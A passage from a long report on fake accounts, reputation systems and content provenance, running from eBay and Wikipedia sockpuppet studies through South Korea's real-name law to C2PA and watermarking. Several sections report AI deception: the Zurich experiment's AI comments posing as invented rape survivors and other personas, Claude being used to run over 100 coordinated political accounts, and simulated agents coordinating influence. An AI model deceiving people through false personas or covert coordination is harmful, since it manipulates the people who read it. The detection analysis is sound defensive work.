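| Cheats every time under a new name that others trust | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Cheats once, takes a new name and pays dues | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arrives as an honest newcomer and pays dues | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

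If people trust newcomers, cheating earns twice as much as honesty. Dues make cheating unprofitable again, but they leave an honest newcomer with half of what an established member earns. Part of the newcomer's loss goes to the member who collects the dues, and the rest benefits nobody.

When people expect to stay a long time, established members need to collect dues in only about half of the meetings. This is enough because cheating gains a person 1 extra in one meeting, while dues leave them with 2 less than fair treatment would. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes or act maliciously, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this. If everyone instead stopped cooperating after any cheating, only real misconduct would lead to punishment, but cooperation would collapse at the first mistake.

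Their own remedy was an identifier that each person could get only once in each community, an early version of a personhood credential.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and a seller's score appears beside each item. Sellers with good scores tend to get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these effects with the help of John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000. Swanson prepared pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names he controlled.

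In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of the lots under the established name sold, against 56% of those under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 18%. Some of the difference may have come from Swanson's previous customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders under his own name.

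New sellers in effect pay dues by accepting lower prices. If a seller took payment for one $15 lot, never sent the lot, and had to start again under a new name, the lost premium would cancel out the gain after about 12 sales. But in a second experiment, with 35 pairs, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. They suspected that most buyers looked only at the total score, where one complaint among a dozen compliments hardly showed.

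### How Wikipedia investigates sockpuppets

Sockpuppets can damage a site without cheating anyone out of money. On Wikipedia, editors decide an article's wording largely through discussion, so one person posing as five can make an unpopular position look well supported.

An editor who suspects this opens a sockpuppet investigation, a public page that lists the accounts and links to specific edits as evidence. Other editors compare the accounts' behaviour. They might find that two accounts make the same unusual spelling mistake, restore the same deleted sentence or always arrive to support each other in an argument. If the evidence justifies a check, one of a small group of volunteers known as CheckUsers can look at the accounts' IP addresses and browser details. Wikipedia restricts this power because the data can reveal where an editor lives or works. It logs every check and keeps the data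 for only about three months.

Technical data can wrongly link two people or fail to link one person's accounts. Two students at the same university may share an IP address and an interest in the university's history, while one person can appear to be in two places by using a home connection and a phone. CheckUsers therefore report degrees of confidence, such as "likely" or "possible", and administrators weigh these alongside the accounts' behaviour.

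Wikipedia also limits what new accounts can do. On the English version, an account generally must be four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly. On some disputed subjects, the requirement is 30 days and 500 edits. A determined operator can meet these conditions. In the 2015 "Orangemoody" case, volunteers blocked 381 accounts used by a group that wrote promotional articles about businesses and demanded money from them. Accounts in the group had made a few trivial edits and waited several days before creating articles.

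### A study of 3,656 sockpuppets

In *An Army of Me* (2017), Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues turned Wikipedia's approach into a program. They used complete records from nine sites, including CNN and Breitbart, with 2.9 million accounts and 62.7 million posts, supplied by Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites. They labelled two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. To avoid labelling people who merely shared an office network, they first removed the most heavily used addresses. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, usually pairs.

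The study counted an account as a sockpuppet if its owner had another one, whether or not the owner was hiding it. Among groups of accounts with the same owner, 403 had nearly identical names and 947 had clearly different ones. In discussions where two sockpuppets with the same owner met, 30% supported their partner's arguments and 10% argued against them, sometimes so badly that they may have been trying to discredit the opposing view.

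Sockpuppets wrote much like comparable ordinary users. They used "I" for 7.6% of their words, compared with 7.4% for ordinary users, and wrote sentences that were half a word shorter on average. Their interactions with one another were far more distinctive. A pair of sockpuppets voted on each other's posts about nine times on average, compared with 0.4 times for a random pair of ordinary users.

The researchers then tested whether a program could recognise sockpuppets from their activity, their writing and other users' reactions. Given one sockpuppet and one ordinary account, it ranked the sockpuppet as more suspicious 68% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It did much better, scoring 91%, when it was given one known sockpuppet and had to find its partner. That score somewhat overstates the program's ability, because the program used how often two accounts had commented together,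 and the researchers had labelled pairs partly by the same behaviour. The study also missed sockpuppets whose owners were careful enough to use separate internet connections.

A score of 68% is too low to justify accusing people. At that level, a program could catch half of all sockpuppets while wrongly flagging a quarter of ordinary accounts. Only about one account in 800 in the study was a sockpuppet, so the program would wrongly flag nearly 400 ordinary accounts for each sockpuppet it caught. It is much safer to start with one proven case and look for connected accounts, as Wikipedia's investigators often do.

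### Links as votes

Search engines faced a similar problem with web pages. In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, described PageRank, which treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If its only link goes to A, it adds 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 to A's score. An average page scores about 1, so a shop that creates 1,000 empty pages, each linking only to the shop's own page, gains about 127 points, more than a hundred times the average. Such a collection is called a link farm, and it is a Sybil attack that uses web pages instead of fake accounts.

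Spammers could also get links from sites that already had good scores. They used programs to post comments containing links to casinos or pharmacies on thousands of blogs. The comments only had to stay online until a search engine counted the links, even if nobody read them.

In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN announced support for "nofollow", a label that a site could attach to a link so that it wouldn't count as a vote for the linked page in search rankings. Blogging programs began adding it automatically to links in comments. Comment spam continued, since posting cost almost nothing and some sites didn't use the label. In 2007 the English Wikipedia applied it to all its external links, which reduced the incentive to plant links there but also denied ranking credit to the good sources its editors cited.

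Search engines also changed how they counted links as votes. In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, which starts with a small set of sites that people have checked and passes trust outward along their links, as Levien's method for Advogato did from its seeds. In 2012 Google introduced an update called Penguin that lowered the ranking of sites with manipulative links. But a business can't control who links to it, so owners worried that a competitor could buy bad links pointing at their site. Google gave them a tool for rejecting unwanted links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to ignore bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Ignoring fake links is safer than penalizing the page that receives them, because a competitor then gains nothing by buying them.

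### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and each member's delta count appears beside their name. On April 26, 2025, the moderators told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly posting AI-generated comments there. The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments over four months.

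The accounts used invented personal histories that suited their arguments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second model estimated the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that person.

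Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to a draft of the study that counted deltas. Ordinary members choose which posts to answer and often don't try very hard, so the comparison wasn't between equally motivated writers. A delta also doesn't show that someone still held the new opinion a week later. But each delta did improve the reputation of an account whose life story was false.

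The draft, quoted by iAfrica, also claims that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the community's rules forbid members from publicly accusing one another of arguing in bad faith. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote afterwards that the company itself had detected many of the accounts, though he didn't describe how. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit refined its automated detection after the incident.

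The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments. They said the subject was important enough to justify this, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the community's posts without experimenting on anyone without their consent.

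The researchers had reason to want a live test, because a downloaded copy of a community can't show whether its members would notice fake accounts. But that didn't justify bypassing the moderators, who had worked with other researchers and could have considered the plan on their members' behalf. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the university's ethics board had initially approved values-based arguments, and that the experiment quickly went beyond them.

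The university at first called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers hadn't followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

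### Accounts that work together

The Zurich experiment tested individual comments, but a political operation can use many accounts to support one another. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had posted the model's refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model". A more careful operator would have removed those posts.

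In April 2025 Anthropic reported a more sophisticated case, in which a commercial operation had used its model, Claude, to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote text and also decided when each account should comment, like or share, according to that persona's politics. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. None of their posts went viral, and the operators seemed to want sustained engagement more than sudden attention. Anthropic could recognise the network because one customer was giving the instructions for all the personas. An operator who ran an open-weight model on private computers would leave no such record with an AI company.

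AI agents may also coordinate without detailed instructions. In a 2025 simulation, Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues put agents with a shared political goal on an artificial social network. Agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed strategy and voted on it. The more organised the team was, the more its members repeated the same points and promoted them at the same time. This suggests that Kumar and colleagues' strongest signal, the relations between accounts, could still work on accounts run by software. An operator could tell the agents to avoid one another, but the network would then lose some of the appearance of mutual support that made it useful.

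### What is still hard to fake

A model can easily give each account its own spelling, interests and opinions, so the writing clues that Wikipedia's editors look for will catch mainly careless operators. A consistent personality used to be more convincing because it took sustained effort to maintain. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) lists it, along with voices and plausible documents, among signals that were once hard to produce and are now easy.

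A long, helpful history is also losing value, because software can now build one. The history deters cheating only if rebuilding it under a new account takes more effort than the cheating was worth. Making 500 careful edits to Wikipedia might take a person weeks, but an operator can leave the work to software. Waiting periods don't limit the number of accounts, since 1,000 accounts opened on the same day will all be 30 days old on the same day. Requiring edits makes a large group of accounts easier to detect. If each of those 1,000 accounts made 500 edits in a month, they would produce 500,000, roughly a tenth of all edits to the English Wikipedia, and somebody would probably notice. Twenty accounts would make only 10,000, which might go unnoticed.

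Account history from before language models became common is harder to fake. An account with thoughtful posts from 2015 probably belonged to a person then, although its owner may since have sold it or had it stolen. If a site gave such accounts extra weight, someone who joined in 2026 could never catch up, however well they behaved.

The accounts' purpose is harder to disguise. If 50 accounts exist to defend one company, they eventually have to appear where people are criticising it. A platform can compare which discussions they enter, whom they support, and which devices and connections they use. Much of that evidence doesn't depend on how they write. Outsiders can see only some of it, so they have to trust the platform's judgment. As on Usenet, real people who agree with each other can still look like one operator.

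Communities can also limit how much influence an unverified reputation gives a user. Slashdot gave even trusted moderators only five points at a time, and Wikipedia still expects an editor with thousands of edits to cite sources that others can check. Members of r/changemyview have no similar way to check a stranger's story of being raped at 15. They could protect themselves from invented testimony by giving less weight to stories from unknown accounts, but many real survivors would only tell their stories under a new name.

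## Closed groups, entry fees and compulsory real names

A site that can't tell honest newcomers from fake ones can make all of them wait for approval, pay, find a sponsor or show identification. Some Usenet groups required approval long before spam became a serious problem.

### A gatekeeper for every post

When someone posts to a moderated newsgroup, their news server doesn't publish the article immediately. It emails the article to a central relay, using an address based on the group's name, and the relay forwards it to the moderators. If they approve the article, they add an "Approved" line at the top and post it, and it then spreads like any other. The Big-8 Management Board's *Moderated Newsgroups* acknowledges that troublemakers can get round this, since anyone can type an "Approved" line. Some moderators therefore use a program called PGP Moose, which signs each approved article and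 cancels any that appear without a valid signature.

*Moderated Newsgroups FAQ* (McKeon, 1996) reports more than 280 moderated groups in Usenet's eight main hierarchies. Many moderators reduced their reading with software that automatically approved articles from listed addresses. They might check a stranger's first article by hand and then add the address to the list. If a group receives 200 articles a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the moderator needs 100 minutes. If 180 come from listed addresses, the remaining 20 take ten minutes. This method assumes that a person who writes one good article will keep doing so, which is a poor assumption when a spammer can use a language model to write a good first article and then post spam.

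Even with such help, moderation took continuous work. Russ Allbery, who moderated several groups and favoured the practice, warned in *Pitfalls of Newsgroup Moderation* (2009) that an ordinary newsgroup can survive on a few dedicated posters, but a moderated one dies without active moderators, however many people want to use it. Groups with a single moderator were especially likely to fail. Readers also had little recourse against a bad moderator because, according to the Board, nobody could force moderators to follow their group's charter.

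Some groups lasted anyway. Levine wrote in *distributed network control* (2021) that he was still moderating comp.compilers, a group about the programs that translate source code into machine instructions.

### Usenet II

In 1997 Allbery and other Usenet veterans started Usenet II, a separate set of newsgroups. Servers could exchange articles in these groups only with "sound" sites, meaning those that made their users follow the rules.

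An article needed a valid email address, which could be anonymous, and could not start a discussion in more than three groups at once. Lange's *Group Proposes Usenet2* adds that the rules banned binary files, such as images and programs. A six-member steering committee decided which groups to create and appointed a "czar" to run each subject area. Administrators could vote to declare a site unsound if it let its users break the rules repeatedly.

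Allbery's *Introduction and INN* explains how to set up a server for Usenet II. The administrator configures it to refuse Usenet II articles from unsound neighbours, and creates a separate feed that sends sound neighbours only articles labelled "4gh". A monitoring program cancels articles that break the other rules. Each site had to control its own users but could choose how.

Critics objected to the committee's power. Hoyt Hudson, an executive at a Chicago internet provider, asked who would decide whether a site was following the rules and called the plan "a Big Brother scenario". *Usenet II* (1998), a news report, quoted an anonymous critic who feared that the label "unsound" could become a bargaining tool in the rest of Usenet too, and who preferred filters that each site set up for itself. Others complained that the committee was a group of acquaintances. Allbery conceded that its formation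 had been exclusive, but said that people discussing it openly on Usenet would have concluded that nobody should do anything new.

By February 1998, 139 servers exchanged Usenet II articles in both directions. That August, in a Usenet II discussion titled *Usenet is ready to go mainstream* (Garner, 1998), one member joked that members could feel virtuous because they had "almost no traffic (of any sort)". Allbery replied that he didn't mind the low traffic. He wrote that "the signal is very high, the noise is nonexistent" and that he could read everything.

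The rules probably explain only part of the lack of spam, since so small an audience was hardly worth a spammer's time. Conversation was lacking because readers could join only if their provider's administrator did extra work, and the people they wanted to talk to were still in the ordinary newsgroups. Moderated newsgroups didn't have this problem, because any Usenet server could carry them.

### Five dollars or a sponsor

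Web forums could set conditions for each person without persuading hundreds of server administrators to agree. MetaFilter, a discussion site founded in 1999, had grown so fast that for long periods it accepted few or no new members. In November 2004 it began selling accounts for a one-time fee of $5. New members also had to wait a week before posting a link to the front page.

MetaFilter's $5 fee, though small for one person, is large for a spammer. It is 50 times the average price of a phone code for an account on X. If each message earned as much as those in the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, an account would have to deliver about 640,000 messages to recover the fee, and moderators would have closed it long before then. Banned users also have to pay again to return. But $5 is worth much more in some countries than in others, and a teenager may have no way to pay online.

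MetaFilter has survived for more than two decades, but it stayed small while Reddit, which was free to join, became one of the largest sites in the world. Reddit also let users start their own communities, so the fee explains only some of the difference. The fee did not pay for moderation either. MetaFilter laid off several staff in 2014 after losing much of its Google traffic and, as a result, much of its advertising income.

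Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers that opened in 2012, instead requires each newcomer to have an invitation from an existing member, and it publishes the whole tree of who invited whom. Suppose a spammer gets an invitation and brings in five fake accounts, each of which invites five more. A moderator who catches any of the 31 accounts can follow the tree up to the first one, remove the whole branch and ask the member who invited the spammer for an explanation. Ordinary sign-up lacks this accountability. It gets weaker if members invite people they barely know. The invitation rule also leaves out good programmers who know nobody on the site, though Lobsters suggests that they talk to members in its chat room.

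Neither site has published an experiment that shows how many good contributors its barrier turned away. The best evidence comes from a much lower barrier. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw studied 136 wikis, sites that their readers can edit, which had stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. An account was free and took about a minute to create. Bad edits fell sharply, but most of the lost edits were good ones. People who wanted to fix one mistake apparently didn't think it was worth registering. A fee, the search for a sponsor, or the introduction that some software projects now require through Vouch would presumably discourage even more of them.

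### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted on them, though users could still appear under a pseudonym. Sites usually checked a user's name and resident registration number, the national ID number, through a credit-rating agency.

The law followed several cases around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and abused private individuals. At first it covered only the largest portals, video sites and news sites. In 2009 the government extended it to any site with more than 100,000 users a day, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. A site that defied an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, about $26,000 at the time.

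The early signs were poor. *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007) reported that the two leading portals, Naver and Daum, began checking names on July 1. Later that month, posts calling for the deaths of 23 Koreans held hostage in Afghanistan flooded the country's portals.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured the effect more carefully. They collected posts from a political forum where people used pseudonyms and from a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names, and counted how many contained any of 34 swear words. They did the same for posts from the same months of 2006, when there was no rule.

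| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Pseudonymous forum, same period in 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter on the pseudonymous forum and hardly changed on the other, as one would expect if the rule worked. But of the 199 users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in the same months of 2006. So the improvement probably came more from changes in who was posting, and how much, than from people stopping swearing.

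Participation also fell briefly. In the first three weeks, the pseudonymous forum had 16% fewer posts a day, though the number of people posting barely changed. Only 31% of people who posted in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. Within six months, posting was well above its old level. Cho and Kim attribute the rise to political events, and South Korea elected a president that December.

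The law was also an imperfect test of identity checks, because most large Korean sites already verified identity at sign-up and existing members didn't have to do anything new when it took effect. Cho and Kim may have measured the effect of publicity about being traceable more than the effect of the check itself. The regulator's own study found a much smaller drop in malicious comments, 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012).

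Later research in China, which introduced real-name rules in 2017, is also mixed. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that posts on an investment site became more informative than those on a rival that adopted the rule at a different time. Li and Hui examined 1.9 million posts on three forums and found that piracy fell very briefly and then increased.

### The breach and the court's decision

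In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, a South Korean portal and social network run by the same company. The country had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Users could change their passwords, but courts refused people's requests for new registration numbers.

Many Korean companies had collected this information before the real-name rule began in 2007, but the rule made them keep it for as long as a post stayed online and six months longer, potentially forever. People could also pass the check with someone else's stolen name and number.

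On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, and that people might be more careful if they knew the authorities could identify them. But it held that the state had less intrusive options, since investigators could often trace an offender through an IP address, and sites could remove or temporarily block a harmful post. In its view, the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers and would probably make many of them keep quiet because they couldn't be sure what the law prohibited.

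The court also found little benefit to weigh against these harms. Research that the regulator itself had submitted showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Foreigners, and Koreans abroad without a registration number, effectively couldn't post. Korean users could move to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage.

Some foreign services had avoided the rule from the start. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) recounts that in 2009 YouTube disabled uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, and the company said the rule therefore didn't apply. *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) reports that Facebook and Twitter were exempt. Before the December 2012 presidential election, South Korea's intelligence service used Twitter accounts for a covert propaganda campaign.

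Requiring real names still has supporters. *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?*, named after the Korean word for malicious comments, describes a later bill that would have made sites display users' IDs. Opponents argued that the bill would in effect bring back compulsory verification. Personhood credentials are meant to work without the store of names that made the Korean rule dangerous.

### New restrictions since 2024

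Some of the recent restrictions began before generated content was the main problem. In February 2024 spammers used scripts to open accounts on small servers in Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and sent messages from them to the rest of the network. They chose unattended servers where anyone could register. Mastodon's developers responded within days. New servers now start with registration closed, and an open server switches to reviewing each applicant if no moderator is active for a week. Servers that review applicants often ask why they want to join, but the answer is as easy to fake as an introduction to a software project.

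arXiv, the free online archive where many scientists publish papers before peer review, tightened its rules twice in three months. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and said that language models had made such papers easy to produce. In January 2026 it changed who may submit at all. A university email address had often been enough for a first paper. Now an author also needs to have published on arXiv before in the same field, or else must find an established author to endorse them. Independent researchers already needed an endorser, so the change falls mainly on students and others at universities who are submitting for the first time.

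The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, took away a reward instead of adding a requirement. Since 2019 it had paid people who reported security flaws. By 2025 fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven, and many of the rest described plausible but nonexistent flaws generated by language models. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments on January 31, 2026, though anyone can still report a flaw. By that spring he said that the worthless reports had largely stopped and that the project was receiving a growing number of good ones, mostly written with the help of AI. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded most of those good reports. Language models had also improved in the same months, so it's hard to tell how much ending the payments contributed.

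In February 2026 GitHub let projects switch off pull requests, its name for proposed changes to the code, or accept them only from approved collaborators. Before that, projects could keep strangers out only for limited periods. The code remains public, and anyone can still change their own copy. But newcomers to these projects lose the usual way of becoming a contributor, which is to offer a small repair and have someone comment on it.

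Digg shows the risk of opening a site to everyone. The news-sharing site was popular in the 2000s, and its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They charged $5 for early access, then opened the new site to everyone in January 2026. Spammers arrived within hours, because search engines still ranked Digg's pages highly. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts but still couldn't trust the votes that decided which stories people saw, and it closed the site in March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, also blamed the difficulty of drawing people away from established rivals. A permanent fee might have kept out more bots, but it would have made attracting people even harder, as Usenet II's organisers had found.

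### What happens to conversations that go private

People can also leave a flooded forum without waiting for its owners to close it. Techdirt's *Imminent Death of Usenet Again* describes how its writer gave up Usenet and got the same things "much more happily" from email lists. Today the equivalent is usually a group on WhatsApp or Discord, where members know one another or at least know who let them in.

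Outsiders can't read these groups, so there is little evidence on whether the conversation in them is better. Membership doesn't keep out falsehoods that members bring in. After rumours on WhatsApp led to mob killings in India in 2018, the company limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. In April 2020 it tightened the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages fell by 70%. Like other limits on volume, this one doesn't depend on a message's wording.

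Closed groups most clearly hurt the people who were never in the conversation. When someone solves a software problem on a public forum, thousands of others may find the answer through a search engine over the following years. If it is solved in a private group, the next person has to ask again, and has to know a person who can let them in. Asking a chatbot has a similar effect. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, the largest public site for programming questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. Many of the people who stopped asking there probably got quicker answers, but nobody else could read them.

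## Signed provenance records for media, compared with email authentication

Pictures often spread beyond the group where they were first posted, to people who usually can't ask the photographer about them. A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. Apps show the records under the name Content Credentials.

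### From the camera to the reader

Suppose Amira photographs a flooded street for a local newspaper. Her camera creates a record, called a manifest, which states, for example, the camera's model, the date, and that the picture came from the camera's sensor. The manifest also includes a hash of the image data, so any later change to the picture will show. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key, and an attached certificate links the matching public key to the camera's maker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do this.

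At the newspaper, Paul crops and brightens the picture. This changes the image data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. His editing program makes a second record that lists both edits and contains a hash of the new version. The program includes the camera's record in the new one and signs the result with its own certificate.

Tom, a reader, opens the picture in a checking tool. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes the checks that follow. The tool verifies the signature, checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted issuers, and compares the hash in the record with the file. If somebody has since pasted a boat into the street, the comparison fails. Tom can also verify the signature on the camera's record, but he can't compare its hash with the original picture because he has only the cropped one. He relies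 on the editing program for that comparison.

Even if every check passes, the street may not have flooded last night, because Amira could have photographed a large print of an old picture. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer.

### Recovering a lost record

The record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot copies the picture but not the record. Resizing a file or converting it to another format can also destroy the record. A tester at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, lost a record by saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere.

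A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder can find. The pattern often survives a screenshot. It can hold far less information than a record, but it may include an identifier that lets a checking service look up a stored copy of the full record.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and a third method, which compares a picture with a database of known ones. They had high confidence only when the file still had a valid record or when its watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. So if a website removes the record but doesn't alter the picture, a watermark can fully restore the record. A screenshot usually has different data from the original, so even if the watermark leads to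 the right record, the hash won't match and the tool can't confirm that nobody changed the picture.

Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks, in some experiments almost perfectly and with little damage to the image. A public decoder makes this easier because an attacker can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer detects the watermark, much as spammers tested their messages against email filters.

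A signed provenance record and a watermark can also disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026) points out that a record can be cryptographically valid and still claim that a human made an image that a model generated. If the image also has an AI watermark, the conflict gives a reviewer a reason to investigate, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests, but a site has to check both signals to notice it.

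Someone can exploit a watermark to discredit a real photograph. Suppose a picture shows a police officer hitting a protester, and the officer's friend uses an AI tool to erase a piece of litter from the pavement. The tool accurately records the edit and adds its watermark. A website that displays only "AI-generated or modified" then casts doubt on the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original image and marking the area that changed, so viewers can see that only the litter was removed.

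### How far the comparison with DKIM holds

C2PA's design has a lot in common with DKIM, the system that mail servers use to sign messages on behalf of a domain.

| | DKIM | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | The message and chosen headers | Statements about the file and a hash of its contents |
| How a checker connects the key to a name | Looks up the key in the domain's DNS records | Checks the certificate against a list of trusted issuers |
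| What a valid signature shows | The domain takes responsibility for the message | The signer made these statements about this file |
| Ordinary handling that breaks it | A mailing list adds a footer | A website resizes the picture or deletes the record |
| Who usually checks | The receiving mail server | A platform, a newsroom or a curious viewer, if anyone |

A valid signature is useful in both systems because it lets a checker consider the named signer's past conduct. A camera's certificate, however, normally names the manufacturer or the product. A mail server can keep a record of whether museum.example sends honest newsletters, but a camera model's good record doesn't show whether the thousands of people who own one are honest. A newspaper's own signature is closer to DKIM, since readers may already have an opinion of the newspaper.

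A missing signed provenance record is weak evidence that a file is fake when most files don't have one. Suppose people share 1,000 pictures of a flood, 100 of them fake, and none of the fakes has a record. If 5% of the 900 genuine pictures have records, 955 pictures have none, and 100 of those (10.5%) are fake, barely more than the 10% among all the pictures. If 95% of the genuine pictures have records, only 145 pictures lack one, and 69% of those are fake. A missing record is then a strong warning, but it also casts suspicion on 45 genuine pictures.

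A news agency could promise to attach a signed record to every photograph, as PayPal agreed with Gmail to sign all its email, so that a missing record would suggest a fake. That would work for photographs a newspaper receives directly from the agency, but not for copies on social media, where a genuine photograph may have lost its record on the way.

The comparison fails because signing is harder to enforce for media than for email. An email usually passes through few servers, and the large inbox providers could make bulk senders sign. A photograph may go from a camera to an agency, a newspaper, a social network, a screenshot and a family chat, and any of these steps can destroy the record. A social network that refused unsigned pictures would have to refuse nearly every picture taken before 2023. No platform has the same reason to accept that loss as Gmail had to reject unsigned bulk mail.

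### What platforms did with the records

In October 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open. Several of the companies involved belonged to C2PA, and Google and Meta sat on its steering committee.

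Indicator ran a larger test that month, with 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

By March 2026 most platforms had improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested platforms with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The generators caused some of the failures, since Meta's didn't appear to add C2PA records. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a news industry standards body, adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. So the system can work when the generator attaches a record and the platform reads it.

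These audits measured labels on content whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the record first or use an open-weight generator that never adds one. YouTube's current rules give creators a small reason to remove it. Since May 2026, YouTube has labelled videos in which its own software detects AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). A creator who disagrees can change that label, but not if the file's metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. Removing the record from a fully AI-generated video therefore lets its creator avoid a permanent label and risk only one that they can take off.

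OpenAI responded to lost records by adding a watermark. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 19, 2026), it announced that its images would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA records, and that C2PA had recognised its products as meeting the standard. It also opened a public tool that checks an image for both signals. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive about whether OpenAI's models made the image. OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July, and in October it began expanding the work to text in the EU.

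The tool recognises only OpenAI's content, so a person with an image of unknown origin may have to try several companies' detectors. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August and could find no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the other companies' detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

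### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them as generated. Systems already on the market got a delay until December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

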